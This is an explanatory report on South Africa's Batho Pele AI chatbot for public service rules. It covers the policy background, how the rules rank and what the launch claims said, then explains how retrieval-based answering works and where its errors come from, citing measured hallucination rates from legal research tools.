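# South Africa's Batho Pele AI chatbot for public servants and citizens

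## The chatbot, the department behind it and the rules it covers

The Batho Pele AI chatbot is a South African government service that answers questions about public service policy, circulars and legislation. Inkosi Mzamo Buthelezi, the Minister for the Public Service and Administration, launched it on Friday 31 July 2026. His department, the Department of Public Service and Administration (DPSA), created it in partnership with Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, and a company called Juicetel. According to SAnews' *DPSA to launch Batho Pele AI Chatbot* (2026), a notice from the government's news agency, the aim is to cut the time public servants spend searching for policy updates and circulars, and the chatbot responds in nine of the country's official languages. DPSA's *Innovation meets impact as Minister Buthelezi launches Batho Pele AI chatbot* (2026), a sponsored newspaper article,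 and ITWeb's *DPSA intros multilingual AI chatbot*, a trade press report, state that the chatbot is also for citizens. A later account of the minister's speech, SAnews' *AI chatbot brings Batho Principles to the future* (2026), implies a launch in late August, but the notice and the sponsored article, both published within days of the event, give the date as 31 July.

### Batho Pele

The name comes from a Sesotho adage meaning "people first". The government took it up in DPSA's *Batho Pele* (1997), the White Paper on Transforming Public Service Delivery, which Zola Skweyiya, then the minister, issued in September 1997. The policy's starting point was a poor opinion of the public service that many public servants shared: unequal provision, especially in rural areas, discourteous staff, complicated forms, and too little accurate and simple information. Its remedy was to treat citizens more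 like customers, even though they cannot take their business elsewhere. Anyone who wants a South African passport has to apply to the Department of Home Affairs, however bad the service. Eight principles follow from this:

1. Consultation: departments ask citizens about the level and quality of services and, where possible, offer them a choice.
2. Service standards: citizens know in advance what level and quality of service to expect.
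3. Access: all citizens have equal access to the services due to them.
4. Courtesy: officials treat citizens with courtesy and consideration.
5. Information: citizens receive full, accurate information about those services.
6. Openness and transparency: citizens know how departments run, how much they cost and who is in charge.
7. Redress: when a service falls below the promised standard, citizens get an apology, a full explanation and a speedy remedy.
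8. Value for money: departments provide services economically and efficiently.

A tool that answers questions relates most directly to the White Paper's rules on information. Departments must keep what they publish up to date, offer it in several media and languages, and write it plainly. The policy also notes that many people would rather hear information than read it, so that they can ask questions and check that they have understood. A conversational tool in nine languages fits that description well. However, the same passage also calls for a name and contact number with every piece of information, and for written material to be tested on the people who will use it, conditions that a chatbot may or may not meet.

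The case for access is weaker. The White Paper treats distance as one of the main barriers, and its suggestions include mobile units and toll-free telephone lines in several languages. A chatbot could spare someone a long journey to ask which documents an application needs, but it would not shorten the trip to a clinic or office for the service itself. On openness, a chatbot that contains the public service rules could explain how a department has to make appointments or handle conflicts of interest, which is part of how departments run. Their costs and performance belong in their annual reports, and the launch descriptions of the chatbot name only policy, circulars, legislation and "other" information. The remaining principles depend mostly on what officials and managers do. For instance, a chatbot can explain how to complain, but the department still has to correct the mistake.

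The White Paper extends Batho Pele to "internal customers", meaning staff and other departments that rely on a department's services, so the policy covers a tool for personnel officers even if the public never uses it. The White Paper also warns that better service "cannot only be implemented by issuing circulars", so by the policy's own terms, making circulars easier to find is only a small part of improving service.

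### The department and the public service

The DPSA mainly makes rules, and runs few services that the public would recognise. Under section 3 of the *Public Service Act, 1994*, the minister sets norms and standards for how departments organise themselves, for conditions of service, labour relations, staff health, information management and ethics, and for reform of the public service. The departments then apply them. Each department has an "executive authority", usually the national or provincial minister in charge of it, who can appoint, promote and dismiss its staff within the DPSA's rules. Buthelezi (2026), in *Public Service and Administration Dept Budget 2026/27*, described the DPSA's task as building the standards, systems and accountability mechanisms on which the whole public service depends.

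"Public service" here means the people who work in national and provincial departments, the offices of the provincial premiers and bodies known in law as government components. It excludes municipalities and state-owned companies. Teachers, police officers and soldiers also have their own laws. In his speech, Buthelezi put the principal members of the Government Employees Medical Scheme at nearly 900,000 in May 2026. This is not a headcount of the public service, but it gives an idea of how many people's pay, leave and discipline the DPSA's rules affect.

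### How the rules rank

Those rules come in several kinds, and an official who finds two that disagree needs to know which prevails.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Parliament | Prevails over everything below it |
| Regulation | The minister, under section 41 of the Act | Binding within the limits of the Act |
| Determination or directive | The minister, under sections 3 and 41 | Binding; a directive may explain or supplement a regulation but may not conflict with the Act |
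| Circular | The DPSA | A notice to departments that announces, explains or changes a rule |

A determination is a decision by the minister on a matter such as a salary scale or an allowance. A directive is an instruction to departments. Many documents are both. Collective agreements between the state and the unions complicate the order, because section 41 of the Act makes the minister's power to issue regulations subject to them.

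The difference between a directive and a circular affects staff. Section 16A of the Act requires heads of department to discipline employees who break the Act or a regulation, determination or directive, but it does not list circulars. A circular's force therefore seems to come from whatever it passes on, so a careful answer about a circular would name the determination or directive behind it.

The rules on training budgets involve every layer. The Act empowers the minister to make regulations. Regulation 75 of the *Public Service Regulations, 2016* allows the minister to issue directives on how departments use their training budgets. One directive covers spending 1% of the personnel budget on training, and a circular instructs departments to implement it. Both documents date from 2013, three years before the regulations under which an official would now expect to find them. The DPSA still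 listed both in 2024, although their age alone would suggest that they had lapsed.

Departments do lose track of this. *Mathibeli v Minister of Labour* (Sutherland, 2014), a Labour Appeal Court judgment, describes one case. Ntsane Mathibeli held a grade 10 post as a legal officer in the Department of Labour. In 2008 the department's director-general approved a recommendation to raise the post to grade 11. By then, a determination of April 2008 had moved all legal posts in the public service to a separate pay scheme, known as an occupation specific dispensation, from 1 May, and departments no longer had the power to regrade them. Yet in January 2009 the department still paid an acting lawyer at grade 11, and in February the Minister of Labour approved a staffing request that described equivalent posts as grade 11. The DPSA did not point out the error until March 2009, almost eleven months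 after the determination took effect, when it issued a circular quoting the determination.

The department abandoned the upgrade without telling its staff. Mathibeli claimed back pay and won before an arbitrator, but lost in the Labour Court and again on appeal. The appeal failed because the upgrade had never received ministerial approval, so the judgment does not settle what legal force a circular has. It does show that the department acted for months against a determination on its lawyers' pay, even though it had lawyers on staff.

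### Finding the rule in force

As a partial remedy, section 42 of the Act requires the minister to have determinations and directives collected in handbooks for the public service. The April 2024 edition, DPSA's *Public Service Handbook* (2024), has 18 pages, most of which consist of titles and links. The rules themselves are in separate files on the department's website, dated from 2000 to 2024.

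Answering a simple question can mean consulting several parts of the handbook. The form for requesting leave is in the first chapter, and the determination on leave is in the fourth. For the housing allowance, the handbook lists a determination and directive from 2018, a circular on implementing it together with two collective agreements, and a 2023 circular that adjusts the allowance. Someone who read only the determination might well get the conditions right but the amount wrong. For disciplinary procedure, the handbook lists a 2003 collective agreement titled as a set of amendments to a 1999 agreement.

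Engineers' pay is harder still. The handbook lists thirteen items under its single entry for engineers and related professions. They include an October 2009 circular, five annexures (two of them updated in July 2011), separate documents for artisans, surveyors and technologists, and a 2013 amendment. There is also a guide to interpreting six collective agreements "read together with" a determination issued under another circular. The answer to a question about one engineer's salary may depend on four or five documents, which the handbook does not combine, though perhaps they are not badly organised by the standards of a large bureaucracy.

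For the recruitment of senior managers, the handbook refers readers to a chapter of another handbook, in a file labelled 2003, and then to its own fourth chapter, which contains a 2024 directive on professionalisation, along with a circular and a list of frequently asked questions. This edition includes nothing that the DPSA issued after 1 April 2024.

Circulars also correct earlier ones, sometimes within weeks. DPSA's *Public Service Vacancy Circular 26 of 2025* (2025) changed the title of a KwaZulu-Natal treasury post advertised in circular 25 from a job in financial reporting to one in inter-governmental relations, and gave applicants more time. Someone who had read only circular 25 would have applied for the wrong job. DPSA's *Public Service Vacancy Circular 34 of 2025* (2025) instructs departments to bring its contents to the attention of all employees, so each department has to pass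 on corrections separately.

The Act itself is also changing. The South African Government's page on the *Public Service Act, 1994* directs readers to a consolidated text with amendments up to 2013, but lists a further amendment from 2014. Parliament of South Africa's *Public Service Amendment Act, 2025* (2026), to which the president assented on 26 March 2026, makes a larger change by transferring the power to appoint staff from executive authorities to heads of department. Its last section leaves the starting date to a presidential proclamation, so publication in the government gazette on 1 April did not bring it into force. Who may appoint a clerk therefore depends on whether the president has made that proclamation and when it takes effect, and an official or chatbot relying only on the text of the new Act could easily get it wrong.

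Finding the right document may also not settle a question. The Western Cape High Court's *Moodley v Public Service Commission and Others* (2024) concerned a 2017 directive that required five years of experience "at a senior managerial level" for certain posts. The province had appointed Anita Parbhoo, who held a middle-management post, to run the Red Cross War Memorial Children's Hospital in Cape Town. Melvin Moodley, an unsuccessful candidate, argued that for public servants the phrase meant five years in the top four grades. The provincial health minister read it as a description of the work, whatever the grade. The Public Service Commission, the independent body that investigates such grievances, found that Parbhoo had senior managerial experience but that shortlisting her still breached the directive. It later agreed with the provincial minister. The parties put more than 1,100 pages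 before the court. They disagreed about what the directive meant, so a tool that quoted it accurately would not have resolved the dispute.

### Terms from computing

Buthelezi told the launch audience that officials would no longer have to search "through 10 documents to answer one question". Whether a chatbot can make that possible depends on a few technologies that the rest of this report refers to by name.

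The Batho Pele chatbot runs on Llama, Meta's family of language models. These programs are trained on large amounts of text and write answers by repeatedly predicting the next piece.

The chatbot is meant to answer from its knowledge base, a stored collection of circulars, directives and legislation. If the knowledge base includes the 2018 determination on housing but not the 2023 circular, answers about housing may be out of date even if they are well written.

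Retrieval means finding the passages in the knowledge base that are relevant to a question, so that the model can use them to answer it. For a question about an engineer's salary, the chatbot would have to find the few relevant passages among thirteen documents.

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or that its sources do not support. For example, a chatbot might invent a circular number, or state the wrong allowance and cite a real circular as the source.

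A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare models. A benchmark for this chatbot might have a few hundred questions about leave, pay and discipline, with answers that DPSA specialists had checked against the rules in force on a given day.

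## What the government, Meta and Juicetel have said

Most public information about the Batho Pele chatbot comes from the department that owns it and from Meta, in a few short texts from July to September 2026. These texts agree on the tool's purpose but differ on whether citizens can use it, and they leave some doubt about how much of it worked at the launch.

### From the first notice to the September articles

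Minister Buthelezi's budget speech to Parliament on 19 May 2026, ten weeks before the launch, did not mention the chatbot. He called digital government fundamental to service delivery but left the detail to his deputy, Pinky Kekana, who may have covered it in the same debate. Two of his remarks apply to the project. He warned that systems fail when people lack the training to operate them properly, and he argued that citizens judge innovation by whether government becomes easier to reach and more reliable, not by pilot projects and presentations.

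The DPSA announced the chatbot in a statement that SAnews reported on Wednesday 29 July. The department credited the idea to a public-private partnership and expected the tool to help public servants, "particularly those in Corporate Services and management roles". A department's corporate services offices handle matters such as personnel and finance. Their staff work out, for example, which housing allowance applies or whether a post can move up a grade.

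At the launch two days later, Buthelezi complained that people seeking information from government had for too long faced delays, been sent to the wrong office and been given too much jargon. He promised that officials would spend less time looking for circulars and give more consistent advice, and that departments would no longer send citizens back and forth when nobody had the answer.

Press articles followed on Monday 3 August. The Daily Maverick, a South African news site, published one under the DPSA's name and labelled it sponsored content, the usual term for articles organisations pay to place. ITWeb published an ordinary news report, but its facts came from the department, the minister's speech and a comment by Thabo Makenete, Meta's head of public policy for Southern Africa.

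SAnews published the fullest account of the speech only on 15 September, quoting it at length. Buthelezi also wrote about the chatbot in a Public Sector Magazine article that allAfrica republished. The article, which marked Public Service Month in September, discusses the chatbot in a few sentences and also covers lifestyle audits, disciplinary backlogs and training programmes.

All of these texts say in nearly the same words that the tool gives "instant access" to policy updates, circulars and legislation. The repetition adds little evidence because the wording came from one department. Neither SAnews nor ITWeb described typing a question into the chatbot or quoted an official who had used it. Their articles are good evidence of what the makers intended, but only weak evidence of how well the tool works.

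### Who can use it, and in which languages

In July the department named only public servants as the chatbot's users. On 3 August the sponsored article and ITWeb's report also named citizens, although ITWeb's opening sentence called it a chatbot "for public servants". In September SAnews and Buthelezi's magazine article again mentioned only public servants. The minister had told the launch audience that the chatbot's purpose was to give public servants access to the rules.

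The speech suggests that officials use the chatbot and citizens benefit because the official in front of them can find the answer. On balance, this reading fits the record better than the alternative, since it matches how the minister described the tool's purpose both at the launch and afterwards. It does not rule out public access, and the department may always have meant to open the tool to everyone but kept its first statement brief.

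A wrong answer could do more harm to a job applicant than to a personnel officer. An officer who gets an odd answer about sick leave probably knows that there is a determination on it and can check it. But an applicant who is misinformed about the experience a post requires may have no reason to doubt the answer, and might not apply.

The accounts of the languages also vary. The department's July notice said the chatbot "is able to" process information and respond in nine official languages, and Buthelezi used the same words at the launch. ITWeb, citing a statement, reported that it "will be able to" do so. The future tense could be a journalist's paraphrase, or some of the languages could still have been to come. Makenete praised the platform for making information accessible in nine languages but gave no dates.

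South Africa has twelve official languages, including sign language. Neither SAnews nor ITWeb listed the nine that the chatbot covers, so their reports do not show whether it can answer in smaller languages such as Tshivenda and isiNdebele. They also did not explain whether it writes its answers directly in each language or translates them from English. A chatbot can respond in a language without responding well, so tests of language models in South African languages give a better idea of what to expect.

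### Faster answers and consistent advice

The makers' most plausible claim is that the chatbot saves time. The DPSA's handbook spreads information on engineers' salaries, for example, over thirteen items, so a tool that went straight to the right paragraph would help. However, neither the department nor Meta has said how much time it would save or how long officials now spend searching. The saving would also be smaller if officials had to open the circular to confirm each answer, as a careful official would when someone's pay depended on it.

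Buthelezi blamed inconsistent advice on officials who could not find the latest circular. That does happen, and a tool that found the right determination might have prevented the Department of Labour's mistake over lawyers' grades. It would have helped less in the Red Cross hospital dispute, which was about what a directive meant. Two departments could ask the chatbot the same question, get the same quotation and still treat their staff differently.

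Consistency also depends on the knowledge base. The minister described keeping it up to date as future work, with the goal that the chatbot's answers would always be "current, correct, and in line with policy". He did not indicate how soon the chatbot would include a new circular after the DPSA issued it. Until it did, officials across the country could consistently give out the old rule.

Some of Buthelezi's claims for the chatbot go well beyond searching. He expected it to bring quicker responses, "consistent decisions" and a more professional, ethical and accountable public service. He presented it as a way of honouring the government's framework for professionalising the public service, but in his budget speech he had tied that framework mainly to appointments on merit and closer oversight of senior posts. A chatbot could remind a selection panel what experience a directive requires,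 but it could not stop the panel from choosing a friend of the head of department.

The minister stressed that the chatbot "does not make decisions" and does not replace human judgement. This is a credible description of its formal role, because none of the accounts suggests that it can approve leave or appoint anyone. In practice, though, its answer can still settle a matter. If the chatbot tells a personnel officer that an employee does not qualify for an allowance, and the officer passes this on without checking, no official has weighed the case and the employee may never submit a claim that anyone could review. Buthelezi wrote in his magazine article that responsibility for services stays with the people who provide them, a principle that also has legal consequences.

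Training could reduce this kind of unthinking reliance, and the minister listed it among the tasks remaining after the launch. He did not say who would provide it. The obvious candidate is the National School of Government, the state body that trains public servants and already runs compulsory courses on digital transformation and cybersecurity.

He also said, according to ITWeb, that the department would deploy the system in line with the constitutional values of transparency, accountability, privacy, security and fairness. He gave no specific measures for upholding any of them. Privacy would depend partly on whether the chatbot stores the questions officials type, since a question about a disciplinary case could easily include an employee's name.

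### Juicetel and the division of work

Juicetel is the least known of the three partners. SAnews, ITWeb and the minister all named it, but none explained what it does, who owns it or why the department chose it. The sponsored article includes a photograph of Juicetel's leaders with those of the DPSA and Meta. Makenete credited the project to "government, the private sector and local innovators", and may have been referring to Juicetel as one of the local innovators.

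In May 2026 Meta launched a government chatbot in Nigeria with the communications ministry, a state centre for AI and robotics, and a local AI company called Publica AI, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria launches Meta-backed AI chatbot for government information access* (2026). If the South African partners divided the work in a similar way, Juicetel may have built the chatbot using Meta's language model and the department's documents. This is a guess based on the Nigerian project, and Juicetel could equally have supplied something narrower, such as the connection to a messaging service.

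The department probably supplies the documents, since it issues the circulars and directives, and the minister described updating the knowledge base as "our task". Meta's contribution presumably includes Llama, but anyone may download Llama's weights under a licence, so a government does not need a partnership with Meta to use it. That Meta is a named partner therefore suggests it gave something more, perhaps engineering help, money or publicity.

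"Public-private partnership" can mean a formal contract that divides costs and risks between the state and a company, or a looser arrangement in which companies donate software and staff time. Even if the partners donated all the initial work, somebody has to pay for computing, updates and support in later years.

### Plans for other services and other countries

Buthelezi plans to expand the tool, ITWeb reported, first across national departments, provinces, municipalities and public entities, and later to frontline services in health, home affairs, social grants, education and local government. In the speech quoted by SAnews, he named SASSA, the agency that pays social grants, and looked forward to Batho Pele as a lived experience "in every office and on every device". He gave no dates, budget or order of priority for the expansion.

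Extending the chatbot to more national and provincial departments should be fairly simple, because the DPSA's rules already apply to them. But municipalities are legally outside the public service, so a municipal personnel officer who asked about promotion could get a correct summary of rules that don't apply to the post. The department would need a separate set of documents for municipal staff, and the chatbot would need a reliable way to determine which set applied to the person asking. The same is true for public entities with their own employment rules.

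Extending the chatbot to frontline services would bring different questions as well as different users. Someone applying for a child support grant wants to know about income limits and documents, and someone at a clinic may want to know whether it has a particular medicine. Other departments would have to supply this information and keep it up to date. Some of it, such as a clinic's stock or the length of a queue, changes daily and does not appear in circulars. Success in answering questions about the DPSA's own rules would therefore be only modest evidence that the same design could handle grants or health care.

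The plan fits the government's wider direction. In his budget speech, Buthelezi argued that South Africans experience government as one state, and he welcomed a law meant to join up administration across national, provincial and municipal government. In his magazine article, he mentioned an approved roadmap for digital government and presented the chatbot as part of that effort. A single place to ask would help someone whose problem involves both a municipality and a national department.

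He also hoped that the partnership would become "a blueprint that other African governments can adapt", citing South Africa's good connections, strong institutions and constitutional commitment to transparency. Nigeria had already launched its own chatbot, GovGuide Nigeria, ten weeks earlier, on 21 May. It also uses Llama and came from a ministry, Meta and a local company. TechCabal saw the Nigerian launch as part of Meta's push to spread its open models in emerging markets, particularly in Africa.

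The two tools have different audiences. GovGuide is for citizens who need government services, including people in rural areas and people who read poorly, and it offers voice and text on the web in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. TechCabal expected poor rural broadband and low smartphone use to limit GovGuide's reach. South Africa could face the same problem if it extended its chatbot to grant applicants. The South African tool starts with the state's internal rules, and few governments have announced similar efforts to make such rules easier to search. A government that wanted to copy it would need to know what it cost, how it was built and how often it gives wrong answers.

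### Details that have not come to light

The news coverage does not answer most of those questions. The answers may be in contracts, tender notices or the records of Parliament's committees, so the department has not necessarily refused to release them.

| Detail | What is on record |
|---|---|
| How users reach the chatbot | A conversational interface, according to Meta; no web address, app or telephone number found |
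| Cost and who pays | Nothing found |
| Contract | A "public-private partnership"; no terms found |
| Version of Llama | Nothing found |
| Hosting | Nothing found on whose computers run it, or in which country |
| Contents of the knowledge base | Policy updates, circulars, legislation and "other" information; no list of documents found |
| Test results | Nothing found for any language |
| Number of users | Nothing found |

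How people reach the chatbot would determine who can use it. Only officials could use it on a department's internal network, whatever the press articles suggest, but citizens could also use it on a public website or messaging service, even if nobody planned for them. The means of access would also affect cost, since people outside government offices would have to pay for their own data.

Outsiders cannot easily apply published test results to the chatbot without knowing which version of Llama it uses. Meta has released models of very different sizes and ages under that name, and a result for one may be a poor guide to another. How the chatbot is hosted determines who could see what officials type into it.

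Test results would be more useful than all the other details combined. With even a short table of benchmark scores for each language, officials could decide when to rely on the chatbot. If the DPSA ran such a test before the launch, it could easily publish the results. Without such a test, the minister had no measured basis for calling the tool a source of "reliable government knowledge".

### The minister's own test

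Buthelezi told the launch audience that "we must measure ourselves by one question": whether the chatbot had made it easier for a citizen to get the information they need. That is a demanding standard for a tool aimed at personnel offices. The chatbot might save an official an hour a day on circulars and still fail by the minister's measure if no citizen noticed a difference.

The chatbot's initial subject matter makes the standard even harder to meet. Rules on leave, grading and discipline mainly concern state employees, although citizens who want a government job also need to know what a post requires and when applications close. Most people come to government for services such as grants, identity documents and health care, which the chatbot is due to cover only later. Even if it does everything its makers promised for the first phase, the public might barely notice it.

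Information can also be easy to get and still be wrong. Someone who gets a wrong answer in ten seconds may be worse off than someone who queued for the right one. The minister seems to have recognised this, since he also wanted a public service that answers quickly, correctly and with respect. A fair measurement would need to check the answers, ask people how easily they got them, and compare the results with figures from before the launch.

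No such figures have been found. In his magazine article, Buthelezi again wrote that citizens' experience is the measure of government's success. He reported 93% compliance with lifestyle audits in 2026 and more than 600,000 enrolments at the National School of Government, but gave no figures for the chatbot.

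## How a chatbot answers from circulars, and where errors enter

No technical description of the Batho Pele chatbot has come to light. The best clue to its design is the minister's remark in the launch speech, quoted by SAnews, that one of the tasks ahead was to "continuously update the knowledge base". This suggests retrieval, because a retrieval system can use a new circular as soon as somebody adds the file. The developers could instead have trained Llama further on the department's documents, but then every rule change would require more training, and the chatbot could not cite the passage behind an answer. They could also give the model every document with each question, which would be slow and expensive for a large collection. Retrieval is the most likely of the three, but the minister's wording is weak evidence.

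### From a file to an answer

Most of the work in a retrieval system happens before anyone asks a question. The developers first collect the documents and extract their text. This is harder with the DPSA's rules because the DPSA handbook links to Word templates and Excel spreadsheets as well as PDFs. The first annexure to the 2008 circular on lawyers' pay, the scheme that the Department of Labour overlooked in the Mathibeli case, is a spreadsheet. A program that read only PDFs would skip it, possibly without warning.

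A second program splits the text into passages, often of a few hundred words each, because whole documents are too large to use as search units. The Department of Public Service and Administration's *Public Service Vacancy Circular 23 of 2026* (2026), one of the weekly lists of government jobs, is more than 170 pages long, but someone asking about a single post needs only one or two of them.

An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The model has learned from large amounts of text to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings, so "sick leave" and "absence through illness" end up close together although they share no words. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector too, and the system compares it with the vector of every passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question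 vector *q* and a passage vector *p*, the formula is:

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖) = Σ *q*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / (√Σ *q*ᵢ² × √Σ *p*ᵢ²)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the vectors, so only their direction affects the score. A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles. For example, if vectors had only two numbers and the question's vector was (1, 2), a passage at (2, 3) would score 8/√65, or about 0.99. A passage at (3, 1) would score 5/√50, or about 0.71, so the system would rank the first passage higher.

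The score measures only resemblance. A repealed rule and its replacement usually cover the same subject in similar words, so their scores are likely to be close, and the repealed rule may well score higher. Vectors are also poor at distinguishing exact figures such as "level 5" and "level 7". Many systems therefore add a keyword search, or a second model that compares the best candidates more closely and reorders them.

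Finally, the system gives the language model the question and the top few passages, with an instruction to answer only from those passages and to cite them. The model usually follows this instruction, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees it. The model can still draw on its original training data, which may include old South African rules or the personnel practices of other countries.

### Two years' experience for a clerk

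Suppose a personnel officer asks whether an advertisement for a level 5 clerk may require two years' experience. The answer depends on a directive that the DPSA sent to departments with its Circular 6 of 2024. According to SAnews' *Directive of professionalisation of public service issued* (2024), the directive waives the experience requirement for entry-level posts on salary levels 1 to 6 that have no supervisory duties. The advertisement should therefore not require two years' experience if the clerk will not supervise anyone.

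Suppose the knowledge base also contains an older recruitment guide that requires two years' experience for level 5 clerks. The guide and the scores below are invented.

| Passage | Date | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Older recruitment guide: clerks on level 5 need two years' relevant experience | 2017 | 0.84 |
| Circular 6 and its directive: no experience for entry-level posts on levels 1 to 6 without supervisory duties | 2024 | 0.79 |

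The guide scores higher because, like the question, it mentions a clerk, level 5 and two years, while the directive covers the same post only in general terms. If the system retrieves only one passage, the model receives the guide, answers that two years is acceptable and cites the guide correctly. The officer gets a wrong answer even though each component worked as designed and the cited document is real.

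Retrieving two passages helps because it also gives the model the directive, but the two rules conflict and there is nothing to indicate which applies. The model might follow whichever comes first, or blend them into a rule that neither document supports. If the system records dates and instructs the model to prefer the later text, the model has a basis for answering no. Marking the guide as repealed works even better, because the system can then remove it before ranking, so the directive ranks first and is included even when only one passage is retrieved.

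The rule first changed earlier than the table shows. In SAnews' *No experience for entry-level jobs is a game changer* (2019), David Mabuza, then deputy president, described an earlier directive that dropped the experience requirement for entry-level posts from 1 April 2019 and told departments to identify suitable posts themselves. A 2017 guide would have been out of date for five years before Circular 6 took effect, and a real knowledge base could easily hold three versions of the rule.

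The waiver appears to be still in force in late 2026. The DPSA expected the directive to take effect on 1 April 2024, and the handbook of that date lists it along with the circular and a set of frequently asked questions. No repeal or replacement has come to light. The later evidence is consistent with the waiver still applying, but it shows only how departments behave, which is weaker proof than an up-to-date official list. SAnews' *Employment and Labour advertises 17 posts requiring matric and no work experience* (2026) describes vacancies from a circular of 13 November, four of them for clerks at R237,453 a year, the salary for level 5.

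The definition of an entry-level post is less certain. Hypertext's *Entry level gov jobs to remove work experience barrier* (2023) reports that the then minister, Noxolo Kiviet, promised a clear criterion for identifying such posts, but also told Parliament that no position up to level 6 would need experience unless it involved supervision. These statements are not quite equivalent. The Department of Public Service and Administration's *Public Service Vacancy Circular* (2026) of 10 July includes a level 4 job driving and operating drilling equipment, for which the Department of Agriculture asked for five years' experience. Either the department did not regard the job as entry-level, or the advertisement broke the rule. A good answer to the personnel officer would be "no, provided that the post is entry-level and has no supervisory duties", and would cite the directive as the authority.

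### When the newest document is wrong

A harder version of the same problem arose in July 2026. Vacancy circular 23, dated 3 July, advertised eleven level 5 posts for human resource clerks in the police service's training division and required at least four years' experience. The Department of Public Service and Administration's *Public Service Vacancy Circular* (2026) of 17 July removed the experience requirement for these posts and for 34 other level 5 posts in the division. The notice gives no reason for the change, but the directive would call for it.

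If the chatbot's knowledge base includes vacancy circulars, it contains the uncorrected advertisement, which would closely match the officer's question and is more than two years newer than the directive. A system that always used the newest relevant passage would choose the advertisement and approve the two years. The newer document should prevail only when both have equal standing, and an advertisement can't establish what a department is allowed to ask for. The system therefore also has to record what kind of document each passage comes from.

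A correction can itself need correcting. On 10 July, a notice removed the experience requirement from 16 police posts in Mpumalanga and called them human resource clerks. A week later, another notice repeated the change but called them administration clerks. Someone asking about those posts would need the advertisement and both amendments, in the right order.

The printed labels are not always reliable either. The circular of 17 July 2026 is headed "No 25 of 2025", but there was already a circular 25 of 2025, the one with the wrong job title for a KwaZulu-Natal treasury post. A program that took the year from the heading would misfile the newer circular and might overwrite the older one. The name "Circular 6 of 2024" is ambiguous. CAJ News Africa used it for a list of job vacancies released on 16 February 2024, a few days before the DPSA issued the circular on experience with the same number.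 An official who searched for that number could get the vacancies instead of the rule.

According to Msomi (2024), in *Over 12,000 interns have been absorbed into the public service*, Kiviet assured Parliament that the DPSA checked job listings against the directive before publishing them. The police advertisements were still published with the mistake, and anyone with less than four years' experience who read them on 3 July had little reason to look again on the 17th. Checking draft advertisements is perhaps one of the better uses for this kind of chatbot, because the rule is short, there are many advertisements, and a personnel officer can easily confirm any warning.

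### Failures and their remedies

Some errors come from missing documents. The knowledge base may lack a circular because nobody uploaded it, because it was a scanned image that the software could not read, or because a link had moved. SAnews and the DPSA handbook gave different web addresses for Circular 6 within weeks of each other. The chatbot cannot detect that a circular is missing, so it answers from the next best passage, which may be the rule that the circular changed. The obvious remedy is to compare the knowledge base regularly with an official register of rules and to show users the date of the last update. The comparison would require the DPSA to keep a more current list than the one it has published, because the April 2024 handbook does not cover anything issued since.

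To keep the chatbot from relying on superseded documents, the department could mark each text with the dates it took effect and lapsed, and with the text that replaced it. The chatbot could then search only the rules in force. Somebody with legal knowledge would have to do the marking, because old rules such as the 2013 directive on training budgets may still apply. Many changes are also partial. If the system treated the 2018 housing determination as repealed because of the 2023 circular, it would lose the conditions for receiving the allowance. The department would still need to keep repealed texts, because an official handling a grievance from 2018 needs the rules that applied then.

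Splitting can separate an exception from its rule. If one passage of the directive ended after "salary level 1-6" and the next began with the condition on supervisory duties, the chatbot could retrieve only the first and advise that a junior supervisor needs no experience. Developers reduce this risk by making passages overlap, splitting at numbered clauses instead of after a fixed number of words, or fetching the neighbouring text whenever a passage matches. Longer passages are harder to match to a question, because a vector that represents several subjects matches each of them less well.

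None of this helps when the exception is in another document. For example, section 76 of the *National Water Act, 1998* (1998), which acts.co.za hosts online, lets the head of the water department appoint contract staff for construction and investigation sites "outside the provisions of the Public Service Act". The waiver of experience depends on the Public Service Act, so it probably does not apply to a clerk on such a contract. The water law doesn't mention clerks' experience, so a search for the officer's question would be unlikely to find it. A specialist could list exceptions in a note to the directive, but the note would include only those the specialist had thought of.

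A chatbot can cite a real source that does not support its answer. The model may add a detail from its training, or stretch a rule beyond its wording, and then cite the closest passage it has. Hypertext made a similar mistake when it quoted Kiviet's statement that posts up to level 6 would need no experience if they involved no supervision, and then reported that level 6 posts would still need it. Developers can have a second model compare each sentence of an answer with the passage it cites and withhold any that do not match, but the second model also makes mistakes, particularly with conditions and double negatives. A simpler safeguard is to print the relevant words of the rule next to the answer so that the official can compare them. This works only if the official reads them, which takes up some of the time the chatbot was supposed to save.

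When the documents don't answer a question, the ranking still produces a top passage, however poor, which is how a municipal officer's question about promotion could bring back public service rules. Developers often set a minimum score below which the chatbot must say it found nothing. But with the invented scores, a minimum of 0.80 would have excluded the correct directive, which scored 0.79, and let through the outdated guide, which scored 0.84. A higher minimum also produces more refusals, and officials who get too many will go back to asking a colleague. It may work better to have the model judge whether the passages answer the question, or to ask the user first which kind of employer is involved, though both methods can fail.

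Translation can add errors at both ends if an official asks in isiZulu or Sepedi and the circulars are in English.

### Measured error rates

Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues (2025) measured how often such failures occur in legal research tools, which use the same basic design on a much larger body of text. In *Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools*, they put just over 200 questions about American law to three commercial products that used retrieval, and to GPT-4, a general model, without retrieval. The questions included ordinary research, recently changed law and deliberately false premises. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

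| System | Share of answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% |
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 43% |

Retrieval therefore reduced hallucinations considerably but was far from eliminating them. The two products with the lowest hallucination rate differed greatly in usefulness. Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions accurately, whereas Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers or refusals to more than 60%, so a tool with a low hallucination rate can still often fail to help.

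A personnel officer would recognise several of the mistakes. Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion laws that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, the same kind of error as citing the old recruitment guide. Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent provision in the bankruptcy rules. When asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision that legalised same-sex marriage, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise, although she had been in the majority.

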